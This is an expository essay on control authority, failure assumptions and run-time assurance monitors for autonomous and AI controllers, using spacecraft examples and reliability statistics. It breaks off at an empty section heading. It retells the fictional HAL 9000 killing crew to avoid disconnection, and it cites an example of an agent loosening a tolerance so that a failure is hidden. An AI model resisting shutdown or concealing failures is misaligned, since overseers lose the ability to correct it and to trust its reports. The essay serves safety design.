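# Control authority in autonomous systems and the assumption that they will not fail

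## What control authority is and what it means to assume a system will not fail

The HondaJet, a small twin-engine business jet, has a cruise speed control that holds the aircraft's speed by adjusting engine thrust. It can adjust thrust only within the narrow band already used to synchronize the two engines, and it engages only when the throttle is in the range typical of cruise. The US Federal Aviation Administration reasoned in its *Special Conditions* (2015) for the aircraft that a system with so little authority should fail only in minor ways.

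Control authority is what a controller can make a physical system do. The controller works in a loop with a sensor and an actuator. The sensor measures something, such as airspeed. The controller compares the measurement with a target and computes a command. The actuator carries out the command by moving, heating or switching something, and the sensor measures the result. The controller may be a thermostat, a few hundred lines of flight code or a large neural network. Errors can enter anywhere in the loop (a frozen airspeed sensor will cause correct software to issue a bad command), but they do physical harm only through the actuator.

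Control authority has four dimensions. Range is how far the controller can move the actuator. The HondaJet system can adjust thrust only within a narrow band, not over the full travel of the throttle. Rate is how fast the controller can move the actuator. Duration is how long it can keep issuing commands. The HondaJet system works only in cruise, while the autopilot is holding altitude. Override is the ability of a person or another system to cancel or replace a command in time. Each HondaJet pilot has a quick disconnect within reach of the thrust levers and can also push the levers, which must move without excessive force.

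An operator has an override only if they can use it in time. If a valve closes in two seconds and the operator needs ten to notice and respond, the operator cannot override it, even if the procedures provide for an override. If the valve were slowed to take more than ten seconds to close, the operator could override it.

An authority limit is a bound on a controller's commands that the controller cannot change, such as a mechanical stop on a valve. A check inside the controller's program is weaker, because a bug that produces a wrong command may also cause the program to skip the check.

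### Authority, autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how much a system decides for itself. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, distinguishes it from automation. An automated spacecraft follows a script and stops to wait for help when it meets something the script does not cover, while an autonomous one makes a choice and carries on. Capability is what a system is competent to do. Authority is distinct from both, although all three often grow together and people tend to confuse them.

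*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes a good example of how an agent's autonomy, reach and capability can vary separately. An AI agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day in the background, working through large volumes of sums with nobody watching. It would have high autonomy but very little reach, and its model might be capable of far more than arithmetic. Another agent might have a web browser and a dozen other tools but ask its user before each step, which gives it more reach and less autonomy. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that it need not rise just because the model gets better.

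Companies already treat their staff this way, since an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil. The framework scores an AI system's capability on one five-level scale and its permitted autonomy on another. Capability sets the upper limit on autonomy, and the level within that limit depends on risk, including whether a mistake can be undone. For example, a coding agent's bad commit to a repository can be reversed, unlike the control commands an agent sends to a chemical process.

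How competent a controller needs to be therefore depends on what it controls. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of trustworthiness as a system's real competence, given its authority and the consequences of its possible actions. By that definition, a mediocre controller limited to a narrow band of thrust can be trustworthy even when a much better one with the full throttle range is not.

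Recent writing on AI agents mostly uses "authority" to mean permission, whereas control engineers use it to mean what a controller can physically affect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines the set of actions an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools and credentials, separately from the upper limit on what its principal has authorised. A language model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to produce a valid order to a stockbroker, and some other part of the system has to refuse that order because the instruction doesn't block it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the same point about organisations, where technical access can exceed formal permission and a written restriction works only if procedures and technical controls enforce it. A program that has the password to open a valve therefore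 has control authority over the valve, even if it has been ordered never to open it.

### The scale of automation

The usual way to grade how work is divided between person and machine is a ten-level scale associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors standard, reproduces it.

| Level | What the machine does | When a person can stop a wrong action |
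|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | Nothing happens unless the person acts |
| 5 | Acts once a person approves | Before the action |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes it within a set time | During the veto period |
| 7–9 | Acts, then reports: always, on request, or when it judges a report necessary | Only afterwards |
| 10 | Acts without human involvement | No built-in point |

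For tasks with high uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to stop at level 4, where the machine suggests a preferred action and a person takes it. Designers of some machines cannot follow this advice because no person could act quickly enough.

The scale covers only override, which is one part of authority. A household thermostat and an unsupervised reactor controller would both be at level 10. The US military's software control categories come closer to describing authority as a whole. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2020) offers them to companies seeking a licence to launch or return a spacecraft. The top category, "autonomous", covers software that commands potentially dangerous hardware with no planned way for anything else to detect an error and intervene before an accident. In the next category, independent safety mechanisms have time to act. In the remaining categories,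 in descending order, software issues commands that something else must complete, only supplies information, or has no bearing on safety. The company combines this degree of control with the severity of the possible harm to determine how rigorously it must develop and test the software.

Software that controls no actuator can still harm people if an operator acts on wrong information from it. The FAA guidance has a separate class, "critical informational", for software whose errors an operator could not readily recognise and might act on.

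### How systems fail

A fault is an imperfection in a system, and a failure is the system's inability to do what it should. A fault may be harmless for years before it contributes to a failure, or it may never contribute to one.

Random failures come from wear, damage or chance, and affect individual units at different times. NC State's *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems* (2025), a set of course slides, lists some for a small circuit board, including a failed voltage regulator, a poorly soldered component and a flipped memory bit. An engineer can list such failures, assign a rate to each and plan for them. Software bugs, according to the same slides, "could do almost anything". They are a kind of design error, which is a mistake in specification, software or training. A design error is present in every copy and appears whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, even if no part has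 worn out. A thousand successful flights are therefore little evidence of how the system will behave on the first flight that meets those conditions.

Redundancy, meaning spare units that can take over, is the classic defence against random failure. Suppose a pump fails to start one time in a thousand. If two pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of the failures are common-cause failures, in which a single cause, such as a bad batch of bearings or a flood in the room they share, stops both pumps. The pair then fails about one time in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. Design errors are even worse, because two computers running the same program on the same data will make the same mistake at the same moment. This is how the Ariane 5 rocket lost its main and backup guidance units together in 1996.

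Regulators account for shared faults, at least in their definitions. The FAA guidance calls a system "zero fault tolerant" if one software fault can lead to harm, single fault tolerant if harm also requires a second, independent fault, and dual fault tolerant if it also requires two or more other independent faults. A backup that shares the first fault therefore doesn't make the system more fault tolerant under these definitions.

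Once something has failed, the system needs somewhere to go. Failing safe means stopping in a harmless state, as a lift does when its brakes clamp on after a power cut. The spacecraft version is safe mode, a simple state in which the craft waits for instructions. In Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems*, a NASA paper on handling spacecraft faults, safe mode is the common automated response, and the ground then works through a ladder of remedies, from a direct command, to a new sequence of commands, to an entirely new load of flight software. (Safe mode has its own false alarms: sensor noise sent the Kepler space telescope there more than once.)

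Stopping is sometimes dangerous. A spacecraft that shuts down its engine halfway through the burn meant to put it into orbit may fly past the planet, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Such systems must "fail operational", which means they keep working through a fault. This demands much more than stopping does, because the system needs a backup that is ready at once and unaffected by the original fault. Run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple backup before the craft crosses a limit, has the same requirement.

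### The assumption of non-failure

An assumption of non-failure is a design decision to treat a component, program or person as always working correctly, and so to make no provision for its errors. Every machine relies on some of these assumptions. The Cassini mission to Saturn had a rule that no credible single failure should prevent it from meeting its objectives, and the spacecraft carried two main engines and four reaction wheels for turning. Bajwa reproduces the mission's list of exemptions from this rule, which included the spacecraft's structure, a burst propellant tank, a short in the cabling and "selected command and data errors". A spacecraft cannot carry a spare structure. The engineers granted the exemptions where large design margins made failure improbable, and they wrote them down, so a reviewer could object to any of them. Assumptions that nobody writes down are more worrying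 because reviewers can easily miss them.

Four of these assumptions are common. The most common is that **the software is correct**. Bajwa found that many engineers in charge of a spacecraft subsystem "are certain that they have a perfect system" and see fault handling as extra software to add later. The US military's software safety handbook, as quoted in slides from the defence industry association NDIA, takes the opposite approach. An analyst drawing a fault tree (a diagram of how faults combine into an accident) must give software error a probability of one unless some analysis supports a lower figure. This rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming the software is reliable, though as a literal estimate it is far too pessimistic, since most software works most of the time. "Correct" can also mean only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong. According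 to the FAA guidance, deficient requirements are the largest single factor in the failure of software projects.

The assumption that the backup is independent usually gets less scrutiny than the backup itself. Two units from different suppliers may still share a power line, a sensor, or a written requirement that both suppliers worked from.

Another assumption is that **the human will step in**. Even the careful HondaJet conditions contain it. They forbid the flight guidance system to create hazardous loads or deviations after a malfunction, on the stated assumption that the pilot begins to correct the problem within a reasonable time. This seems fair for a trained pilot with a hand near the levers, but much less so for someone who has watched a screen for months without incident. In their review of research on trust, Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to start out assuming that automation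 is perfect, then lose that trust quickly after an error. The FAA human factors standard describes two results of relying too heavily on automation: users miss problems that the machine fails to flag, and they accept its wrong answers without checking. Early training may make new users less likely to accept wrong answers, but it is less likely to stop them from missing unflagged problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* explains that a human approver is a real safeguard only with enough information, competence and time, and a practical ability to refuse. Many approval screens would not meet these conditions.

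Finally, designers assume that **the off switch will work**. A disconnect can fail like any other component, and it may depend on the computer it is supposed to disconnect. The FAA was stricter with Honda on this point. It required a disconnect for each pilot, and it required the company to assess what would happen if a pilot pressed the disconnect and the system stayed engaged. Designers of much larger systems should ask the same question.

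The best-known fictional example of the assumption is Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL 9000, a computer from a series with a reputation for never making an error, runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It controls the doors, the small repair pods and the life support of the crew members in hibernation. When HAL reports an antenna fault that appears not to exist, the two astronauts who are awake plan to disconnect HAL. It uses a pod to kill one of them, shuts off the hibernators' life support and refuses to let the other astronaut back into the ship. He gets in through an emergency airlock that opens by hand and pulls out HAL's modules one at a time.

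Frost counts HAL among the popular images that make mission managers nervous of autonomous software, and wrote in 2011 that the technology was nowhere near HAL's level. People who discuss the film mostly discuss HAL's motives, but the ship's designers deserve some attention too. They gave one computer authority over the doors, the pods and the life support, so a simple wiring fault affecting the same systems could have killed the same people. A twin computer on Earth caught HAL's mistake about the antenna, but this did not stop HAL. The manual airlock and removable modules could help only a crew member who was still alive to reach them.

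### Why spacecraft keep coming up

Real spacecraft face a milder form of the same problem, because help is far away. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so even if a controller on Earth reacts instantly to a fault there, the command arrives more than two and a half seconds after the fault. That delay is awkward but workable for slow tasks. Mars is between about 3 and 22 light minutes away, depending on where the planets are. Watson, Johnson and Trevino, in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles*, work with a delay of up to 20 minutes each way for a crewed Mars mission, and 41 minutes before a response arrives. They would hand tactical decisions to the vehicle and its crew from two light minutes out, where a response takes five minutes.

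Some spacecraft manoeuvres end before controllers on Earth can know they have begun. A Mars lander takes roughly seven minutes to descend through the atmosphere, so for most of the planets' positions it has landed or crashed by the time the first signal of its entry reaches Earth. The distance that prevents controllers from overriding the craft is the reason they give it so much authority. It also rules out most repairs. Engineers can send new software as long as the radio works and the craft can point its antenna at Earth, but they cannot replace hardware such as a valve.

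Designers also have to make these choices with less evidence than they would like, because a spacecraft often isn't fully tested until its mission. Hobbs and colleagues point out that no laboratory on Earth fully reproduces the radiation, gravity and dust of space. Testing autonomy in orbit is expensive and can cause a collision that scatters debris into the path of other satellites.

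## How authority determines the damage an error can do

Designers who cannot fully test a spacecraft before its mission have to estimate how often its controller will err, and the estimate may be poor. They can say much more about what an error could do, since that depends on thrusters, valves and clocks that they can measure on the ground. Risk combines the two:

*expected harm = chance of an error × harm if it happens*

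The harm an error does depends on how much authority the controller has, how long the error continues before something stops it, and whether anyone can undo the result.

Suppose a company halves a controller's error rate and then lets it command twice the thrust. If harm is proportional to thrust, the company has gained no safety, and harm may rise faster than that. A stuck thruster that is twice as strong gives a craft starting from rest twice the speed in the same time, and the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed. If harm is proportional to energy, half as many collisions with four times the energy do twice the expected harm. A monitor that takes twice as long to shut off the thruster also doubles the speed. The company's change does improve safety if an error would wreck the craft at either level of thrust, because the extra thrust then adds no harm and halving the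 errors halves the risk.

Reversibility, which the ExxonMobil framework already takes into account, matters as much as force. On a spacecraft, operators can usually reverse a bad pointing command while the batteries last, but they can't recover burned propellant. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives the example of an AI agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this would also hide the evidence that something was wrong. An agent that could only read the logs might misjudge the problem just as badly, but it couldn't change the settings. DeBardeleben would set an agent's limits partly according to how likely the institution is to notice a failure, which seems right because people can't undo an error they haven't noticed.

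### A spacecraft approaching a station

A supply craft is approaching a space station at speed *v*. A fault in its controller fires the main thrusters, which accelerate the craft towards the station at *u*. After *τ* seconds a monitor cuts the controller off, and a backup then brakes the craft at *b* until it stops.

During the fault the craft travels *vτ + uτ²/2*, and its speed rises to *v + uτ*. The distance it then needs for braking is the square of that speed divided by *2b*. The total is:

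*D = vτ + uτ²/2 + (v + uτ)²/(2b)*

Let the approach speed be 0.3 m/s and the backup's braking 0.01 m/s², which is what a half-newton thruster gives a 50 kg craft. With no fault, the craft can stop in 4.5 m. With the fault, it needs more:

| Time before the monitor acts | Distance needed if *u* = 0.01 m/s² | Distance needed if *u* = 0.05 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 4.56 m | 4.68 m |
| 5 seconds | 7.75 m | 17.25 m |
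| 60 seconds | 76.5 m | 652.5 m |

With the stronger thrusters and a five-second delay, the craft travels only 2.125 m before the monitor acts, but by then it is moving at 0.55 m/s and needs another 15.125 m to stop. The stronger thrusters add about 12 cm to the total distance when the delay is a tenth of a second, 9.5 m when it is five seconds, and 576 m when it is a minute.

Rearranging the formula shows why the backup's strength matters so much:

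*D = v²/(2b) + (1 + u/b)(vτ + uτ²/2)*

The first term is the ordinary stopping distance. Each metre that the craft travels during the fault adds *1 + u/b* metres to it. That is two metres if the controller and the backup are equally strong, and six if the controller is five times as strong. Fitting bigger main thrusters without strengthening the backup therefore means that each second of delay adds more to the stopping distance.

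The distance a craft travels because of a fault does harm only if the craft reaches the station. Suppose the fault begins 10 m out and the monitor takes five seconds to respond. The craft with weaker thrusters stops 2.25 m short, while the one with stronger thrusters hits the station at about 0.38 m/s, faster than it was approaching before the fault. Halving the error rate would not make up for the stronger thrusters in this case, because the weaker ones cause no collisions.

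The calculation assumes that the monitor works and that the backup has its own thrusters. If the fault is a valve stuck open and the backup needs the same valve, the craft can't brake. The calculation also treats the path as a straight line. This is reasonable for the short cases but only a rough approximation for the longest one, where braking alone takes five and a half minutes and the orbit would bend the path.

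A designer could shorten the distance by weakening the main thrusters, speeding up the monitor, strengthening the backup or approaching more slowly. A designer could also add a timer that closes the thruster valve after two seconds, whatever the controller commands. The timer has to limit the total firing time as well as the length of each burst. MCAS, the software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, could move the tail only a limited amount at a time, but it could do so repeatedly.

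### Run-time assurance and the Simplex architecture

The monitor in this example acts only after a fault appears. A better monitor would check every command before it reaches the thrusters. Run-time assurance works this way, and many versions build on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) were mainly concerned with factories in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. Plant managers kept outdated software because an earlier change had shut down the line, and they had no safe way to try anything better. The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority, which makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they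 upgrade a majority and the upgrade has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues proposed controllers that could issue different commands as long as each met the safety requirements. *Simplex* pairs a complex controller, for performance, with a simple one, which may perform less well but must keep the system safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

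In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts a list. A small verified program prevents the fast one from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the user gets a sorted list however bad the fast program is.

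Controlling a machine is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a thruster command is correct. It is often possible to check whether the craft could still recover after carrying it out. So in each cycle, perhaps ten times a second, a Simplex system does the following:

1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the craft to predict its position and speed at the next check if it carries out the command.
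3. The monitor tests whether the backup could keep the craft safe from that position and speed.
4. If it could, the command goes to the thrusters. If not, the backup takes over.

The switching rule must also specify when the complex controller regains control. This can happen as soon as the danger passes, or only after a set condition is met, such as a human operator's approval.

Step 3 depends on the set of recoverable states, which is smaller than the set of allowed ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. Its state is allowed because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. For the supply craft, a state is recoverable if the speed is no more than √(2*bd*), where *d* is the distance to the station. That limit is 0.45 m/s at 10 m and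 0.14 m/s at 1 m.

Run-time assurance therefore sets an authority limit that changes with distance from the station. The complex controller can use full thrust far away but can hardly accelerate close in. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the relevant delay is a tenth of a second, and a craft with strong thrusters needs 4.68 m to stop. Strong thrusters with this monitor are far better than weak thrusters with a monitor that takes a minute.

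For a more complicated machine, engineers may be unable to write down the recoverable set. The monitor can instead simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the whole path is allowed and ends somewhere the craft can safely stay. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe, so the backup can be a complicated program too. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the craft follows the last one that passed the check.

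If the guarantee's assumptions hold, the craft never leaves the allowed states, whatever the complex controller commands. Engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof, and the proof doesn't get harder as the controller gets more complex. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited audience members to put any bugs they liked into the control program, and report that control could improve but not get worse. They also built a version with three computers, in which two monitor the one in control. They proved that the system replaces a faulty controlling computer within two sampling periods, which sets an upper bound on *τ*. But those periods start when the violation becomes detectable, which may be some time after the fault begins.

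Sha also cites the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one could handle.

### Where the guarantee fails

The monitor's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model it uses to make predictions. If the backup thrusters deliver half the braking the model predicts, the monitor will still allow the craft to travel at 0.45 m/s when it is 10 m from the station, but the craft will need 20 m to stop.

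Late braking does similar damage. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes flight tests of a learned controller on InnoCube, a small satellite. The satellite's reaction wheels, which spin to turn it, sometimes took up to about 20 seconds to start. If the supply craft's backup took 20 seconds to start, the supply craft would travel another 11 m in the case with strong thrusters and a five-second delay.

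Damage during a mission can also make an accurate model of the machine inaccurate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, add a second monitor that estimates how far the machine has departed from its model and switches to a more robust backup when the gap gets too large. Their design also relies on assumptions of non-failure: that sensors and actuators do not fail, that engineers know how far damage could change the machine's behaviour, and that the monitor and backup have no bugs.

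A shared sensor is probably the easiest of these problems to miss. If the complex controller and the monitor both read a range sensor that shows 20 m when the true distance is 10 m, the monitor will approve a speed with a stopping distance of 20 m. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues recommends checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings fall within a reasonable range, but the false 20 m reading would pass both checks. Catching the error would take a second sensor of a different kind or a comparison with earlier readings.

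*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the complex controller, one crash can stop all three. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part or make it late, and describes work on putting the simple part on a separate chip that operating-system faults can't reach.

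Finally, the backup needs a safe state to put the craft in, and not every craft can simply stop. A spacecraft near a station can coast around it at a safe distance without thrust, if it has enough fuel to reach the right orbit. InnoCube's fallback was to stop sending commands and drift, which was acceptable only because its solar panels produced enough power even while it tumbled. The monitor never had to use this fallback in the reported tests. A robot arm that let go while catching a satellite might do more damage than the original fault, so it may need a backup that can hold on or retreat under control. Such a backup is much harder to keep simple.

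### The cost of too little authority

There is also a good case for stronger controllers, because a controller that can't do much harm often can't prevent much either. Suppose the station drifts towards the supply craft, which has to move 10 m sideways to get clear. This takes 20 seconds at an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² and about 45 seconds at 0.01 m/s², by which time the two may have collided.

Designers can avoid some of this conflict by limiting authority in one direction only. The supply craft could have weak thrust towards the station and full thrust away from it, as long as nothing is behind the craft. But sometimes the dangerous action is necessary. A docking craft has to touch the station, and many docking mechanisms need a small closing speed to latch. A monitor that enforced √(2*bd*) until contact would never let them latch.

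Switching to the backup carries its own risk, so any evaluation of a monitor has to count needless switches. Suppose a controller would cause a collision on one approach in 10,000. A monitor prevents all of these collisions but needlessly aborts one approach in 20. If one abort in 1,000 ends in a collision, the needless aborts cause one collision in 20,000 approaches, and the monitor has halved the risk. If one abort in 200 ends in a collision, they cause one collision in 4,000 approaches, and the craft would be safer without the monitor.

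A sudden change of controller can itself cause problems. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of pacemakers, which are sensitive to minute control changes, and proposes blending the two controllers' commands instead of switching abruptly. Repeated switching can also wear out actuators. People also lose patience with false alarms. During the development of automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighter aircraft, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

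Filtering interferes less than replacing an unsafe command outright, because a filter chooses the safe command closest to the original. If the controller commands full thrust and half is the most that would be safe, the craft gets half. However, filtering takes more computing and more mathematics to verify. It also needs access to the low-level commands. A monitor that receives only high-level instructions, such as the next point to fly to, tends to intervene more often than necessary.

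The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues advises against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the job, or where engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. A monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. This is good advice, and engineers should probably consider it earlier in most projects, since a simple controller doesn't need elaborate protection against its own errors.

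### Hard limits around learned and language-driven controllers

Learned controllers are the obvious candidates for this treatment because nobody can verify a large neural network the way they would a few hundred lines of code. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) examines how to combine a high-performance controller, such as one that has learned by trial and error, with a conventional fallback that has safety guarantees.

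Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, report flying a neural network in orbit on a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. The network only chose where to point a sensor, aiming within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. Other software turned the satellite. The authors note that early experiments have concentrated on pointing, probably in part because it is safer to test. A badly pointed satellite may lose power or contact with Earth, but these risks are more manageable than those of moving it around.

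In flight, when the Sun came close, the network turned the sensor away from the target, as its designers intended, and so stopped meeting the pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds. The team then applied a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts performance from activity inside the network, to the flight data. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes earlier. Six minutes is a long time compared with the station example. But this was a single scenario, similar to those used to build the watchdog, and the Sun's position caused the decline, not a fault, so the result is only mild evidence that the watchdog would catch a real error. The paper leaves the performance of the guardrails, which would change the network's commands, to a later paper.

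Language models make the problem more serious because they can misunderstand what an operator wants. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Takubo, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a typed command into a flight path near another spacecraft. A neural network drafts a path that fits the command. A conventional optimiser then looks for a nearby path that strictly satisfies every hard constraint, though it may not find one. A separate monitor rejects commands that are too unlike the training examples. The paths matched the commands over 90% of the time in simulated spacecraft operations and on a laboratory robot.

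An error rate approaching 10% would be alarming if the network fired the thrusters directly. Here a misunderstood command should instead produce a safe path that does the wrong thing. This is a big improvement, but the optimiser can enforce only the constraints someone has given it. Collision rules won't prevent an inspection of the right solar panel when the operator asked for the left.

Better language models will reduce these misunderstandings. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* includes tests of OrbitTAMP, a planner for spacecraft rendezvous, that changed only the program translating commands into mission settings. The best language model got 98 of 100 new commands exactly right, and 98 of 100 in the clipped style of radio messages. Hand-written rules got 92 and 57. The language model still got two commands in every hundred wrong, which is a reason to keep the hard constraints.

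Another reason to keep language models away from the thrusters is that they are slow. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a language model supervises a fast conventional controller. The model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, while the controller keeps the machine stable. If the model fails to respond, the controller keeps using the last settings it received.

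In their survey, Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the language model as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. If the error in a setting is bounded, the resulting error in the controller's command is at most that bound multiplied by a constant, which measures how strongly the commands respond to the settings. This constant is, in effect, the language model's authority. However, Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and allow that they may be less rare than engineers would like, so the bound is not guaranteed. A fixed limit on each setting would guarantee one however wrong the model was. Someone would still have to prove that the machine stays stable for every setting within the limits, and Du and Chan call the widespread lack of such proofs the field's central open problem.

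## Whether testing, redundancy or proof can justify assuming no failure

Engineers who leave out a limit or a backup usually believe that some component will effectively never fail, because it has passed its tests, has a spare, or has been proved correct. For example, a fixed limit on the settings a language model chooses would be unnecessary if the model never chose a wrong one. Tests, spares and proofs are all good reasons to expect a component to work most of the time, but leaving out the protection takes much stronger evidence.

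How much stronger depends on the possible harm. In civil aviation, a flight-critical system should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, it has a hundred possible failures. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's life to about one, each of these failures can occur only about once in a billion hours.

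### What a clean test shows

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e^(−λT)*. If *λ* equals 3/*T*, that probability is *e^(−3)*, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean test would be even less likely. So after *T* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that:

*failure rate ≤ 3/T*

A 1,000-hour test without a failure supports a claim of at most three failures per 1,000 hours. Supporting a claim of at most one failure per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Engineers can divide the hours among several copies of the system, but a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would still need a thousand years.

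A similar rule applies when counting events instead of hours. If an AI system has carried out 3,000 switching operations at a substation without a dangerous one, its operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such operations are dangerous. Spacecraft offer much less evidence. Ten safe Mars landings in a row by the same design would show with the same confidence only that the chance of a crash is below 26%.

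Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A unit that exactly met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten to be tested.

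They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Nobody could check whether the trend holds that far beyond the data.

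Debugging finds fewer failures over time because testers tend to find the most frequent bugs first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Strictly speaking, then, any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours. A company that retrains its controller's neural network every month and runs a thousand copies collects about 730,000 hours on each version. At best, that supports a claimed failure rate of about four per million hours.

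Testing is adequate for more modest claims. Littlewood and Rushby think it is feasible to show that a protection system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. By the rule above, this takes about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. Testing can support even stronger claims about systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system got one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test, testers could check it against the one-in-a-billion target in 16 months. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't save time this way.

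All these figures rest on the assumption that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. That assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a fault triggered by one in a billion random inputs may be triggered by every input the attacker sends.

This gap has long existed in official standards. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

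### Whether a good record fills the gap

The obvious reply is that engineers already know something about a system before they test it, such as how simple the design is, how little it differs from an earlier one that worked, and how well the team's other products have done. Some complex systems have been extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

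They accept that such knowledge counts, but show that it adds little when put into numbers. Someone who starts with no opinion and then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. They can reasonably believe after those 1,000 hours that it will probably last a million only if they believed roughly the same thing beforehand. A good record for the development method doesn't justify such a belief. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable system *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it will do so next time is *(n + 1)/(n + 2)*, again starting from no opinion. After ten successes out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will fall short, even if it is as similar to the others as its makers believe.

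Littlewood and Rushby are more hopeful. They argue that a long record without failures should make people lean towards thinking a program has no dangerous faults at all, rather than faults that very rarely cause failures. They think the record of software certified to the strictest aviation levels supports this. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* extends this idea by using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems as evidence about a new one.

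Testing without failures seems to justify more confidence that a program is faultless, but how much more depends on how rarely the suspected faults would cause a failure. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be faultless or to fail once in 1,000 hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the engineer can be almost certain that it is faultless. If the alternative is a program that fails once in a million hours, the same test raises the engineer's confidence from 50% to only about 50.2%. The test therefore provides almost no evidence against rare faults, which are the ones that matter for a system meant to run without a backup.

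### Two channels and a shared cause

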